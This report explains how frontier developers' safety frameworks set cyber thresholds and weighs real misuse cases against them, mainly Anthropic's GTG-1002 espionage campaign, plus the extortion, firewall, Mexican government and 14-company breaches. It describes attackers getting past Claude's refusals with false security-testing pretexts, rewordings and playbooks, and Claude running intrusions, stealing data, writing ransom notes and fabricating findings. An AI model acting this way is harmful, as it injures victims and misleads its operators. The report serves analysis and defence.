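# Real-World Misuse Reports as Evidence That AI Cyber Capabilities Exceeded Safety Framework Thresholds

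## How developers define and judge dangerous cyber capability

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies, called safety frameworks, that set out which protections the company promises to have in place once a model acquires certain dangerous abilities. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google has a Frontier Safety Framework for Google DeepMind's models. All three cover cyberattacks, along with biological and chemical weapons and AI that speeds up AI research.

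Since 2025, criminals and state hackers have used AI coding agents in real attacks. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a model that writes and runs code and uses other software over many steps. Much of what outsiders know about these attacks comes from misuse reports, which are published accounts by a model's developer or an outside security team of how attackers used the model. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic published a report on a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. Some readers took these reports as proof that developers had underrated their own models, which the developers had examined before release and judged to be below the dangerous level. Whether a report can overturn such a judgement depends on what the judgement was, and in 2025 companies made different kinds of judgement.

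### How a judgement leads to safeguards

Safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025) ties each threshold to a set of measures called an AI Safety Level (ASL) Standard. ASL-2, which was the default, includes training the model to refuse harmful requests, automatic detection of misuse, and security that can stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 requires defences that withstand persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question, and much stronger protection of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run elsewhere.

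A determination is the developer's recorded judgement on whether a model has reached a threshold or poses a stated risk. At Anthropic, staff first check whether a new model is "notably more capable" than the last one they assessed in full. If it is, they map out who could misuse the model and how, run tests, try to get the best performance a realistic attacker could, and estimate how much the results will improve before the next assessment. They record their findings in a Capability Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then make the determination and share it with the board before the model is released.

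If Anthropic's staff cannot show that a model is far enough below a capability threshold, the company treats the model as having crossed it and raises the safeguards, even if it has not found the model to be dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time but kept it at ASL-2, with no new safeguards.

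OpenAI and Google have similar procedures under other names. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests with pass marks set in advance and send the results to a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it has not and recommend nothing further, or ask for closer study, for instance by outside experts. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI relies on a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", not on the scores alone. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), testers use alerts meant to trigger some way before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, Google's name for a threshold. Google considers a model that reaches no such level to pose an acceptable level of severe risk. A model that reaches one needs a safety case,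 a written argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough, before Google releases it outside the company.

The public learns of a determination mainly from the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and what it concluded from them. The card describes the model before release, under conditions the developer chose, while a misuse report describes what somebody did with the model afterwards.

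### The terms the thresholds depend on

A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no fix exists when an attacker uses it. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. A hardened target is a well-defended system whose owners install updates promptly, restrict who can log in and watch for intruders. Many real networks lack such defences, and breaking into one of those is weaker evidence of skill than breaking into a hardened target.

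Uplift is what attackers can do with a model beyond what they could do with the other tools they have. A model may carry out a large part of an attack and still give little uplift if freely available hacking software would have worked as well. Measuring uplift requires a baseline, and developers use different ones. Google compares with a world "without generative AI". OpenAI tracks a risk only if attackers could not create it at the same scale and cost with existing tools and no frontier AI, and it gives the tools of 2021 as an example. Anthropic compares with the online resources of 2023 when it assesses weapons risk, but one of its cyber criteria refers to "what is currently possible". The choice of baseline can change the result, because once every attacker has capable AI tools, a new model may add little to what is currently possible but a great deal to what was possible in 2021.

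A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to divide up tasks. The same model can do much more with a good scaffold than in a chat window, and all three companies have committed to testing their models with scaffolds. OpenAI treats any single round of these tests as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use. Some tests use a cyber range, a simulated computer network where testers see whether a model can carry out an attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, describes tests on ranges of 25 to 50 machines, in which the model had to break in, find its way around and steal the most valuable data.

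### The lines OpenAI and Google drew

OpenAI distinguishes two levels of dangerous cyber capability, High and Critical. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI says a model could do this by either "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" or "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". It introduces these two ways with the word "including", so others might also count.

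The Critical threshold is far higher. A model with tools meets it if, with no human help, it can find zero-days of every degree of severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them. A model also meets it if it needs only a general goal to invent a new plan of attack and carry it out from start to finish against hardened targets.

Before OpenAI releases a High model, it must have safeguards against misuse and tighter security around the model. Large-scale use inside the company requires further safeguards in case the model misbehaves on its own. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has worked out what adequate safeguards would be. When OpenAI updated the framework in April 2025, it explained that High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while Critical capability could create new ones. The framework defines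 severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks cyber capability because of the risk of harm on that scale, but those figures are not part of the High threshold. A model that could automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets would be High even if nobody had yet done much damage with it.

In a later post on cyber resilience, OpenAI described High more loosely. There, a model is High if it can write exploits that work over a network against unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or if it can "meaningfully assist" people who are carrying out complicated, hard-to-notice break-ins at companies or industrial sites. Assisting with an operation takes much less capability than automating it from end to end. A case could therefore meet the post's description but not the framework's, so anyone who claims that a model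 was or was not High should say which text they are using.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a statement of 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra, a model then still in development, had reached its upper threshold, Critical. OpenAI had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, at High. It did not stop work altogether, but it paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and set up monitoring for risky actions wherever the model worked as an agent.

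Google has a single cyber threshold, Cyber Uplift Level 1. A model reaches it by giving attackers "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale". Unlike OpenAI, Google includes the scale of harm in the threshold itself. But expected harm depends on probability as well as size, so Google could conclude that a model had reached the level before any severe attack took place. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of the policy, dates from April 2026 and keeps the same cyber wording. It recommends somewhat tighter security for a model that reaches the threshold. It also adds a lower tier of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, though Google has set none of these for cyber.

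These thresholds are defined in words, so someone has to decide what "reasonably hardened" or "sufficient uplift" means in a given case. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber thresholds of a range of developers, finds many of them only weakly connected to empirical evidence, and favors numerical thresholds. The developer Magic has one in its policy, which treats a model as critical if, among other things, it cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding zero-days at least tenfold. Meta describes outcomes instead, such as the automated takeover of a fully patched corporate network, which an investigator could at least compare with a real incident. Under OpenAI's and Google's wording, two people can agree on every fact of an attack and still disagree about whether the model used in it crossed the threshold.

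### What Anthropic had in place of a cyber threshold

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy has formal thresholds for two subjects, CBRN weapons and the automation of AI research. It lists "Cyber Operations" in a separate table, labeled "Ongoing Assessment". Anthropic described the capability as the "ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples were "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains" (several exploits that work in sequence), developing complex malware, and "orchestrating extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions".

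Anthropic deliberately left the threshold open, though that wording reads like one and Jackson and colleagues list it in the threshold column of their comparison, with "N/A" for the risk level. Anthropic explained that neither the exact level nor the right safeguards were clear yet, and that a higher standard might prove unnecessary by the time models got that far, for example because defenders could use the same abilities. In the meantime, it promised to consult experts, test its models before or after release, write up notable results, and consider restricting access to models with advanced cyber skills. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic repeated that the policy had no formal cyber threshold "at any ASL level".

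The same system card contains yardsticks of a less formal kind. Anthropic wrote that it was looking for capabilities relevant to three threat models, that is, accounts of who might do harm with a model and how:

- More "high-consequence attacks by lower-resourced, less-sophisticated non-state actors". In general this would take "substantial automation of most parts of a cyber kill chain", the sequence of steps from scouting a network to stealing from it or damaging it.
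- "Dramatically increasing the number of lower-consequence attacks". Anthropic's example is ransomware, software that locks up a victim's files until the victim pays, aimed at small and medium-sized firms. The model would have to scout for victims and automate much of the attack.
- "Increasing the number or consequence of the most advanced high-consequence attacks", above all those of states and other sophisticated groups. Anthropic added that a model might give this kind of uplift while producing a smaller share of the attack.

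The remark about a smaller share affects how one should read any claim about the percentage of an attack that an AI carried out. That percentage is close to what Anthropic was watching for when the attackers are unskilled, but it is a poor guide to how much the model helped a state's own hackers. A model that did one hard task well might help them more than one that did nine-tenths of the routine work.

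Considering these threat models, Anthropic believed that current models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not yet have the abilities needed to "substantially increase the number or scale of cyber-enabled catastrophic events", though it warned that those abilities were improving quickly. This judgement is narrower than the threat models because it concerns only catastrophes. A wave of ransomware attacks on small firms could be dramatic without being considered a catastrophe.

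The claim that a model "exceeded its threshold" means different things at different companies. If an attack showed that an OpenAI model had High capability when OpenAI had determined that it did not, the company might have released the model without safeguards that its own framework requires. Google would be in the same position with a model that had reached Cyber Uplift Level 1. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP set no cyber threshold, so no Claude model could exceed one under that version. An attack could still show that Anthropic's stated judgement was false, which would be embarrassing and possibly alarming, but would not have required any particular set of safeguards. For Claude Opus 4, failing to rule out dangerous CBRN capability was enough to bring in ASL-3, but Anthropic had attached no fixed consequence to failing to rule out dangerous cyber capability.

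### ASL-3 and hacking

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released under ASL-3, but no cyber result could have triggered that level because Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Anthropic's system cards are unclear about this in places. The May 2025 card lists cybersecurity among the areas in which the policy requires tests to determine a model's safety level, and the September card mentions cyber tests "for both ASL-3 and ASL-4 thresholds". Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 because of the CBRN threshold, with biology as the main concern. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same protections as "a precautionary, provisional action" because the model did better on many tests than Claude Opus 4.1, which already had them. The improvements Anthropic listed included cyber skills, but its stated concern was that it could not rule out that the model had passed a threshold requiring ASL-3, which could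 not have been a cyber threshold.

When Anthropic first activated the ASL-3 protections, it described the deployment measures as "narrowly focused on preventing the model from assisting with CBRN-weapons related tasks" and said they "do not aim to address issues unrelated to CBRN". These measures rely mainly on classifiers, automatic filters that check the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of weapons information. ASL-3's security measures make the model harder to steal but do nothing to stop a customer from misusing it. In the autumn of 2025, the defences against someone trying to break into a network with Claude Code were more ordinary. The model was trained to refuse, Claude Code had some extra instructions about malicious files, and monitoring could lead Anthropic to act against the account.

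## The GTG-1002 espionage campaign and the dispute over how much Claude did

Almost everything the public knows about the GTG-1002 campaign comes from Anthropic, whose model the attackers used. The fullest account is its thirteen-page report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025, along with a shorter online summary under the same title. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, has since added details in interviews, and Logan Graham, who heads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, has added others in sworn testimony to Congress.

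### What Anthropic found

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code. Over the next ten days, its investigators determined the operation's extent, banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organizations and brought in the authorities. They concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had targeted roughly 30 organizations: large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

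The investigators confirmed only "a handful of successful intrusions". The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) puts the number at up to four, or about one target in eight. In some cases the attackers stole sensitive information. Anthropic told the newspaper that the attackers had not broken into any part of the US government, but would not say whether they had tried. Some coverage confused targets with victims. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, for instance, reports that the group breached "at least 30 different organizations".

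The attackers automated their requests to Claude with a scaffold, which Anthropic calls a framework. It passed small technical jobs to several instances of Claude Code and collected the results. Claude ran ordinary security tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other software. The attackers got around Claude's training to refuse by hiding the purpose of the work.

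Anthropic believes this was the first documented cyberattack that an AI carried out at scale largely without human intervention. It contrasted the attack with an extortion case it had disclosed in August, in which a person directed the operation throughout.

### Who did what in each phase

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. In the first, people did nearly everything. They chose the targets, and an operator entered one into the framework, which then set Claude to work.

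The second phase was reconnaissance. Claude catalogued the targets' systems, examined how users logged in and noted possible weaknesses. It worked on several targets at once and kept a separate record for each. In one of the successful break-ins, it mapped the victim's internal network and identified the most valuable systems, such as databases. Anthropic describes this work as nearly autonomous, but Klein told CyberScoop that Claude then gave its list to a person, who had to review it before Claude started the next step.

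In the third phase, Claude looked for vulnerabilities and wrote and tested code to exploit them. It then wrote up its findings for a human operator, who decided whether to go ahead with the real attack. In one example in the report, Claude spent one to four hours on this sequence, including the first steps after the break-in, and the operator spent two to ten minutes. The flaw in the example is a familiar type of web vulnerability. Anthropic did not say whether anyone already knew of this particular flaw, so the report does not establish that Claude found a zero-day.

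The fourth phase began once the attackers were inside a network. Claude collected passwords and the certificates that systems use to identify one another, then tested which systems each one gave access to. It used the ones that worked to move further into the network, which security professionals call lateral movement. People reviewed these credentials and decided whether Claude could use them on especially sensitive systems.

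Anthropic saw the most autonomy in the fifth phase, data collection. At one technology company, Claude searched databases, extracted records and sorted what it found by intelligence value. In the report's timed example of this work, Claude ran for two to six hours, during which it also created a hidden account for later access. The operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the findings and approving what to take.

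The sixth phase, documentation, ran alongside the others. Claude kept files on the systems it had found, the credentials it had collected and the progress of each attack, so that the operators could stop and resume or pass the work to a colleague. Anthropic lists no human decisions for this phase. It found evidence that the group later handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying, but does not describe what those teams did.

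Anthropic acknowledged that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source security-testing tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, and that their own development work went into connecting these tools to Claude. It also acknowledged that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". For example, Claude reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

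The report does not name the version of Claude involved, a serious gap for anyone comparing the campaign with a determination, since developers make determinations about particular models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, so the attackers must have begun with an older model, but Anthropic offered several at the time. Anthropic gave slightly more detail in a later threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), saying that the misuse described there involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

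### What the 80–90% figure measures

The campaign became famous for Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80–90% of the work, but Anthropic has described that work in different ways. According to the report, Claude did 80–90% of "all tactical work", while people contributed "10 to 20 percent of total effort". According to the website summary, the attackers used AI to perform 80–90% "of the campaign". Graham gave two more versions at the congressional hearing (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). He wrote in his statement that Claude automated 80–90% of the campaign's tasks, and said in his spoken remarks that the attackers automated that share of the work "that previously required humans to do". PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* notes the difference between the report and the summary but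 leaves open whether it is just a rewording.

Claude's share of the whole campaign could be much smaller than its share of the tactical work, because the tactical figure leaves out the labour of building the system. Klein told CyberScoop that "the hardest part of this entire system was building this framework", and that people had done it. Somebody also had to set up the connections between Claude and the security tools.

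Anthropic has not published the calculation behind the figure, but it cites the operation's tempo, number of requests and patterns of activity. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second. (The summary at first had "thousands of requests per second", which Anthropic corrected a day later.) Anthropic wrote that the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". The tempo does show that nobody was typing each request, but a program that fed Claude a series of jobs could produce the same tempo, and the attackers had written such a program. Anthropic writes in one passage of the report that Claude broke complex attacks into smaller tasks, and in another that the framework's own logic tracked the attack and managed the move from one phase to the next. This leaves unclear how much of the direction came from Claude and how much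 from code that people had written in advance, and the percentage does not separate the two.

The figure is not a simple ratio of hours either. In Anthropic's two examples, the operator accounts for only about 3–5% of the total time, whether one pairs the shortest times or the longest. Anthropic must have measured something other than time, or included human work that does not appear in the examples.

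Two to ten minutes is also a short time to review several hours of work by a model that makes things up. Anthropic wrote that the operators had to validate all of Claude's claimed results carefully, and Graham testified that this took up more of their time. Perhaps the operators were careless, or perhaps they checked the results on their own machines, where Anthropic could not see the work. Anthropic acknowledges that it has only "visibility into Claude usage", so its estimate would probably miss any work the attackers did elsewhere and understate the human share.

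Klein thought the work would have taken a team of about ten people, and Graham's "preliminary estimate" was that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under a single human operator. These estimates probably don't independently support the 80–90% figure. One operator in a group of eleven is about 9% of the staff, which leaves about 91% for Claude, and Graham cited the 80–90% figure as an example of what he meant.

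The estimate is still believable as a description of who carried out the steps between human approvals. It fits the division of labour in every phase except the first, when people did nearly everything. It is much weaker evidence of how much skill the attackers needed, because most of the skilled human work that Klein described took place before Claude received its first job. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that the hackers ran their attacks "literally with the click of a button", but he also told CyberScoop how much human work had gone into the system they used.

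### What the critics doubted

Some security researchers did not believe Claude could have done so much. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, who told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can". He wanted to see logs, and asked why the models would give attackers "what they want 90% of the time" when everybody else had to put up with flattery, refusals and hallucinations.

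Tentler's complaint probably reflects what many professionals experienced with these tools in 2025, but it misreads Anthropic's estimate, which is of how much of the work Claude did, not how often it succeeded. By Anthropic's own account, most of the attempted break-ins failed and Claude often reported things that were not true, which is not far from what Tentler says he sees.

Other critics accepted that something like the campaign had happened but questioned Anthropic's description of it. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, calls it "a hybrid model" in which an AI coordinated the steps under human direction. She doubts the 90% figure because it is difficult to link the phases of an attack without people checking the results, and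 she thinks existing frameworks and scripts could be similarly efficient. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University finds many of the details plausible, including the errors and the small number of victims, but suspects that Anthropic overstated the AI's autonomy.

Their doubts fit what others knew of the available tools. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that researchers who spoke to Ars Technica, The Guardian and other outlets had found that agents could not yet complete multi-step tasks without human input and did not automate attacks much better than decades-old hacking tools. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* mentions Hexstrike, a package that lets AI agents operate more than 150 security tools but still needs a lot of work from human experts. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, so this objection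 applies only to the models of September 2025. It also conflicts less with Anthropic's account than it may seem to, because GTG-1002 had human experts too.

The two sides disagree even less about whether the attack was new. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here". Graham told Congress that the campaign had produced no fundamentally novel techniques and had applied existing methods at scale. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president who testified beside him, also spoke of "commodity tools that we already have".

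They disagree about whether combining the known pieces in this way was an important change. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, told Live Science that the attacks were "trivial and not scary" but that he was scared by how much of the orchestration the AI had run. Michael Coates, a former security chief at Twitter, made a similar point at the hearing. Bob Rudis of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, quoted in PC Gamer, concedes that AI speeds things up and probably saves labour, though only for a tiny fraction of attackers. He thinks it "doesn't expand the threat model in a meaningful way".

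This disagreement is about uplift. Graham testified that the attack showed current models could uplift "dedicated, sophisticated groups", and he defined uplift relative to what the same people could do without models. His evidence was the comparison with a ten-person team. But a capable state group without Claude would still have its scanners and scripts, so it would not have to do everything by hand. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that nobody outside knew which tasks AI had truly accelerated and "what could have been done with standard tooling". Finding out would require comparing the group's results using Claude with its results using its other tools, and Anthropic has published no such comparison.

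A few critics questioned Anthropic's motives. The researcher Daniel Card called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. The article also says that in 2024 Anthropic's security chief at the time claimed a Claude model could find complex vulnerabilities with trivial prompting, then backtracked when a researcher pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the bug and its fix.

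Anthropic has interests at stake. Graham, for example, used his testimony to argue for restricting sales of advanced chips to China. These interests are a good reason to want independent evidence, but they do not show that Anthropic's account is false. A company that only wanted to advertise its model would have had little reason to report that the model made up credentials or that most of the break-ins failed.

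Anthropic attributed the campaign to Chinese state-sponsored hackers based on the infrastructure they used, their choice of targets and their working habits, which included keeping Chinese office hours, with breaks for lunch and national holidays. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that such hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could build their own, and she suggested that they had wanted people to notice. China's embassy in Washington replied that tracing cyberattacks is complex and accused the United States of using the subject to "smear and slander" the country. China's foreign ministry complained that Anthropic had offered no evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. If Anthropic is right about the group, the campaign is better evidence of what a model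 can do for skilled hackers than of what it can do for amateurs, although Anthropic warned that less experienced groups could now "potentially" mount attacks on this scale.

### The missing technical indicators

Anthropic's report contains no indicators of compromise, which security companies usually publish when they report on an attack. These are traces, such as internet addresses, domain names and the digital fingerprints of malicious files, that other organizations can look for on their own networks. The report also does not name the open-source tools the attackers used. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," Beaumont wrote. A security specialist who goes by djnn complained that hardly any of the information could be verified, and that Anthropic had not explained how a defender could recognize an AI agent on a network.

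The Stack points out that others had been more specific. In October 2025, the security firm Volexity published a report with indicators on another hacking group believed to have links to China. Volexity concluded with high confidence that the group was using language models, partly because of the tempo of its campaigns and its nonsensical decisions.

Anthropic says it did share indicators, but not with the public. Klein told CyberScoop that the company had given them to technology firms, research labs and others it has information-sharing agreements with. Graham repeated this under oath and said the recipients included other leading AI developers. This answers part of the complaint, since these partners could look for the same attackers. But a hospital or small company without such an agreement got nothing it could use, and independent researchers still had no way to check Anthropic's account.

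Publishing the indicators would not have settled the argument about autonomy, however. An internet address or a file fingerprint can help confirm a network break-in, but it cannot show whether a person or a model decided on the next step. To judge that, outsiders would need the kind of material that Tentler and Easterly asked for, such as logs, prompts, code samples and a record of how often people had to intervene. Volexity investigated from the victims' side and had to infer that the attackers were using AI, whereas Anthropic could watch the AI at work but saw little of what the attackers did without it.

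### What later records add

The campaign now has an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques that security teams use as a common vocabulary. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains it, attributes the campaign to an actor with a "likely China nexus", which is more cautious than Anthropic's "high confidence". The entry matches the attackers' actions to about 25 techniques in the catalogue, from scanning for vulnerabilities to creating a local account. These matches support Graham's statement that the methods were not new. But MITRE cites one source for all the techniques, and its descriptions closely follow Anthropic's report. The entry contains no new indicators and no evidence from victims, so it should not count as independent evidence of the campaign.

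Besides the estimate of a ten-person team and the admission about novelty, Graham told the congressional hearing on 17 December 2025 that Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks of the attackers' first confirmed offensive activity. He also confirmed that the model had needed human approval to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, use stolen credentials and decide what data to take. These statements carry more weight than a company blog post because he made them under oath, but they still rest on Anthropic's own investigation.

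Politicians' descriptions varied as much as those in the press. *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025), which announced the hearing, called the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", a fair summary of the six phases. At the hearing, Josh Brecheen, a subcommittee chairman, said the attack had shown that complex campaigns could now run with "little to no human interaction". The website summary, however, mentions perhaps four to six critical human decisions per campaign.

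Anthropic has since shared more technical evidence. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, reported that the company's September 2026 threat report included indicators of compromise and in-depth analysis of several campaigns, and that security experts had largely applauded it. The threat report doesn't include GTG-1002 because it covers activity that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards.

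## Other documented attacks carried out with AI coding agents

Anthropic had disclosed a similar attack, an extortion case, three months before GTG-1002. From February 2026, outside security teams also began to publish cases, usually because an attacker had left working files where others could read them. These cases are valuable because they do not rely on the model developer's own account.

### The extortion case of August 2025

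Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal, labelled GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal data and then threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. Anthropic describes the operation as "potentially affecting" at least 17 organizations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. It reports that Claude extracted records from a defence contractor, healthcare providers and a financial institution, but does not say how many of the 17 lost data.

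Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak points, helped collect passwords inside the networks, disguised malicious programs as ordinary software and sorted the stolen files. It also read victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic reports demands of $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, though elsewhere in the report it says some were higher. It does not say whether anyone paid.

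Anthropic presents this as a case in which one person had the impact of a whole criminal team, and writes that Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions", such as which data to take. But Claude Code worked from a standing file of instructions that set out the attacker's preferred methods and a cover story about authorized security testing. An attacker with preferred methods probably knows a fair amount about breaking into networks, and Anthropic does not rate the attacker's skill, so this is a weak example of an amateur doing an expert's work.

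Outsiders could check very little of this. The report does not name the model version or the victims, and its sample documents are simulations Anthropic wrote to show what the originals were like. Anthropic shared the technical indicators with "key partners".

The same report describes two cases more briefly, and in these the attackers' level of skill is clearer. A British seller of ransomware apparently could not write encryption code without Claude's help, yet offered working kits for $400 to $1,200. Outsiders could find the seller's advertisements on criminal forums, but Anthropic does not report any attack that used the kits. The other case involved a skilled Chinese group that used Claude for nine months against targets in Vietnam and appears to have compromised major telecommunications companies and government databases. The group used Claude as an adviser and programmer, and Anthropic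 does not claim that Claude ran the campaign.

### Amazon's firewall case

In February 2026, Amazon's security staff reported on a Russian-speaking criminal or perhaps a small group who had left attack plans, source code and victims' details on a publicly accessible server. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), the attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. There were probably fewer victims than devices, because some organizations owned several.

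The attacker got in through firewall login pages that were open to the internet and protected by weak passwords with no second authentication factor. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the firewalls. The attacker then moved deeper into some networks, took complete password databases from several organizations and tried to reach their backup servers, which criminals often do before they deploy ransomware.

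AWS rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium and attributes most of the remaining capability to AI. At least two commercial AI services, which AWS does not name, supplied custom tools and step-by-step plans. The investigators recognized the AI's work partly by its style, such as code comments that merely repeated function names. They thought a set of tools this large would normally indicate a well-resourced development team.

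The attacker's notes also record many failures. When a target had installed its updates or closed the relevant connections, the attacker usually could not adapt the plan and moved on to an easier target. In notes on one confirmed victim, the attacker admitted that the most important systems were "well-protected". The notes are unusually good evidence of the limits of AI assistance in early 2026, because criminals rarely publish their failures and the developers' reports focus on what worked.

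It is less clear that the case involved a coding agent. Amazon describes a person who used AI for planning and programming and then struggled to carry out the plans, with no mention of a model running commands on victims' networks. Amazon also published two internet addresses the attacker had used, which gave other security teams a starting point for checking its account.

### The Mexican government breaches

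The following week, the Israeli start-up Gambit Security described a more autonomous attack. A hacker had used Claude to break into Mexican government systems and steal 150 gigabytes of data, including voter and civil registry files and documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. That number of records exceeds Mexico's population. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) lists eight affected bodies, from the federal tax authority to Monterrey's water utility. Gambit later raised the count to nine.

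Gambit's later technical report gives figures that Anthropic never gave for GTG-1002. According to a summary by the security news site Hackread, Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands on the government's computers. The hacker wrote 1,088 prompts, which produced 5,317 commands over 34 sessions, or roughly five per prompt. The 75% is clearly a share of commands, whereas it is unclear what Anthropic's 80–90% counts. But it doesn't measure difficulty, since a command that lists the files in a folder counts as much as one that breaks into a server.

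The attacker claimed to be seeking a bug bounty, a reward that organizations pay people for reporting security flaws. When the attacker also asked Claude to delete logs, Claude flagged the request as suspicious, responding that a legitimate tester would want to document the work. The attacker then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed playbook, and Claude mostly complied. Gambit found evidence that the attack exploited at least 20 vulnerabilities. It did not link the attacker to any known group. The playbook and prompts do not establish how skilled the attacker was, and someone else may have written the playbook.

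Check Point, another security company, notes that researchers learned what had happened only after they recovered material from the attacker's servers. Anthropic then investigated Gambit's findings, banned the accounts and confirmed that the hacker had kept probing Claude until its safeguards failed. This is one of the better-supported cases because both an outside team and the model's developer confirmed the attack.

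The attack is well established, but its full extent is not, and other parties disputed parts of Gambit's account. Gambit said the hacker had asked ChatGPT for advice on moving through the networks and avoiding detection, but OpenAI said its tools had refused. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state government of Jalisco also denied being breached. Public bodies have reasons to deny breaches, but Gambit also had a reason to want a big story, because Claims Journal reports that it announced $61 million in funding the same day.

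### The low-skilled attacker and the 14 companies

OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* (June 2026) provides the best evidence of an amateur attacker. A friend of the researchers discovered that an intruder was using his server to attack other people, and copied the intruder's working directory before cleaning the machine. The intruder had installed Claude Code and Codex on the server itself, so the directory held logs of more than 1,000 sessions, including the prompts and the agents' tool use, reasoning and refusals. The files documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

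Claude did almost all the work. The attacker often typed little more than "recon this", in prompts full of spelling mistakes, and left Claude to find exposed services, look for weaknesses, write the exploit code and collect the data. OALABS Research classifies the exploit work as N-day development, meaning the flaws were already public. The attacker was inexperienced and careless. He once asked Claude to improve a CV that included his full name, and the researchers concluded that he was probably a young man in Addis Ababa.

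Over those sessions, Claude blocked the attacker nine times and Codex blocked him once. He usually got past a block by rewording the request and insisting that he was doing authorized security testing. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), most blocks came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data, which a real tester would have no reason to ask. He eventually got answers, including a report called "Goldmine" in which Claude ranked the companies by how much they might be worth to him.

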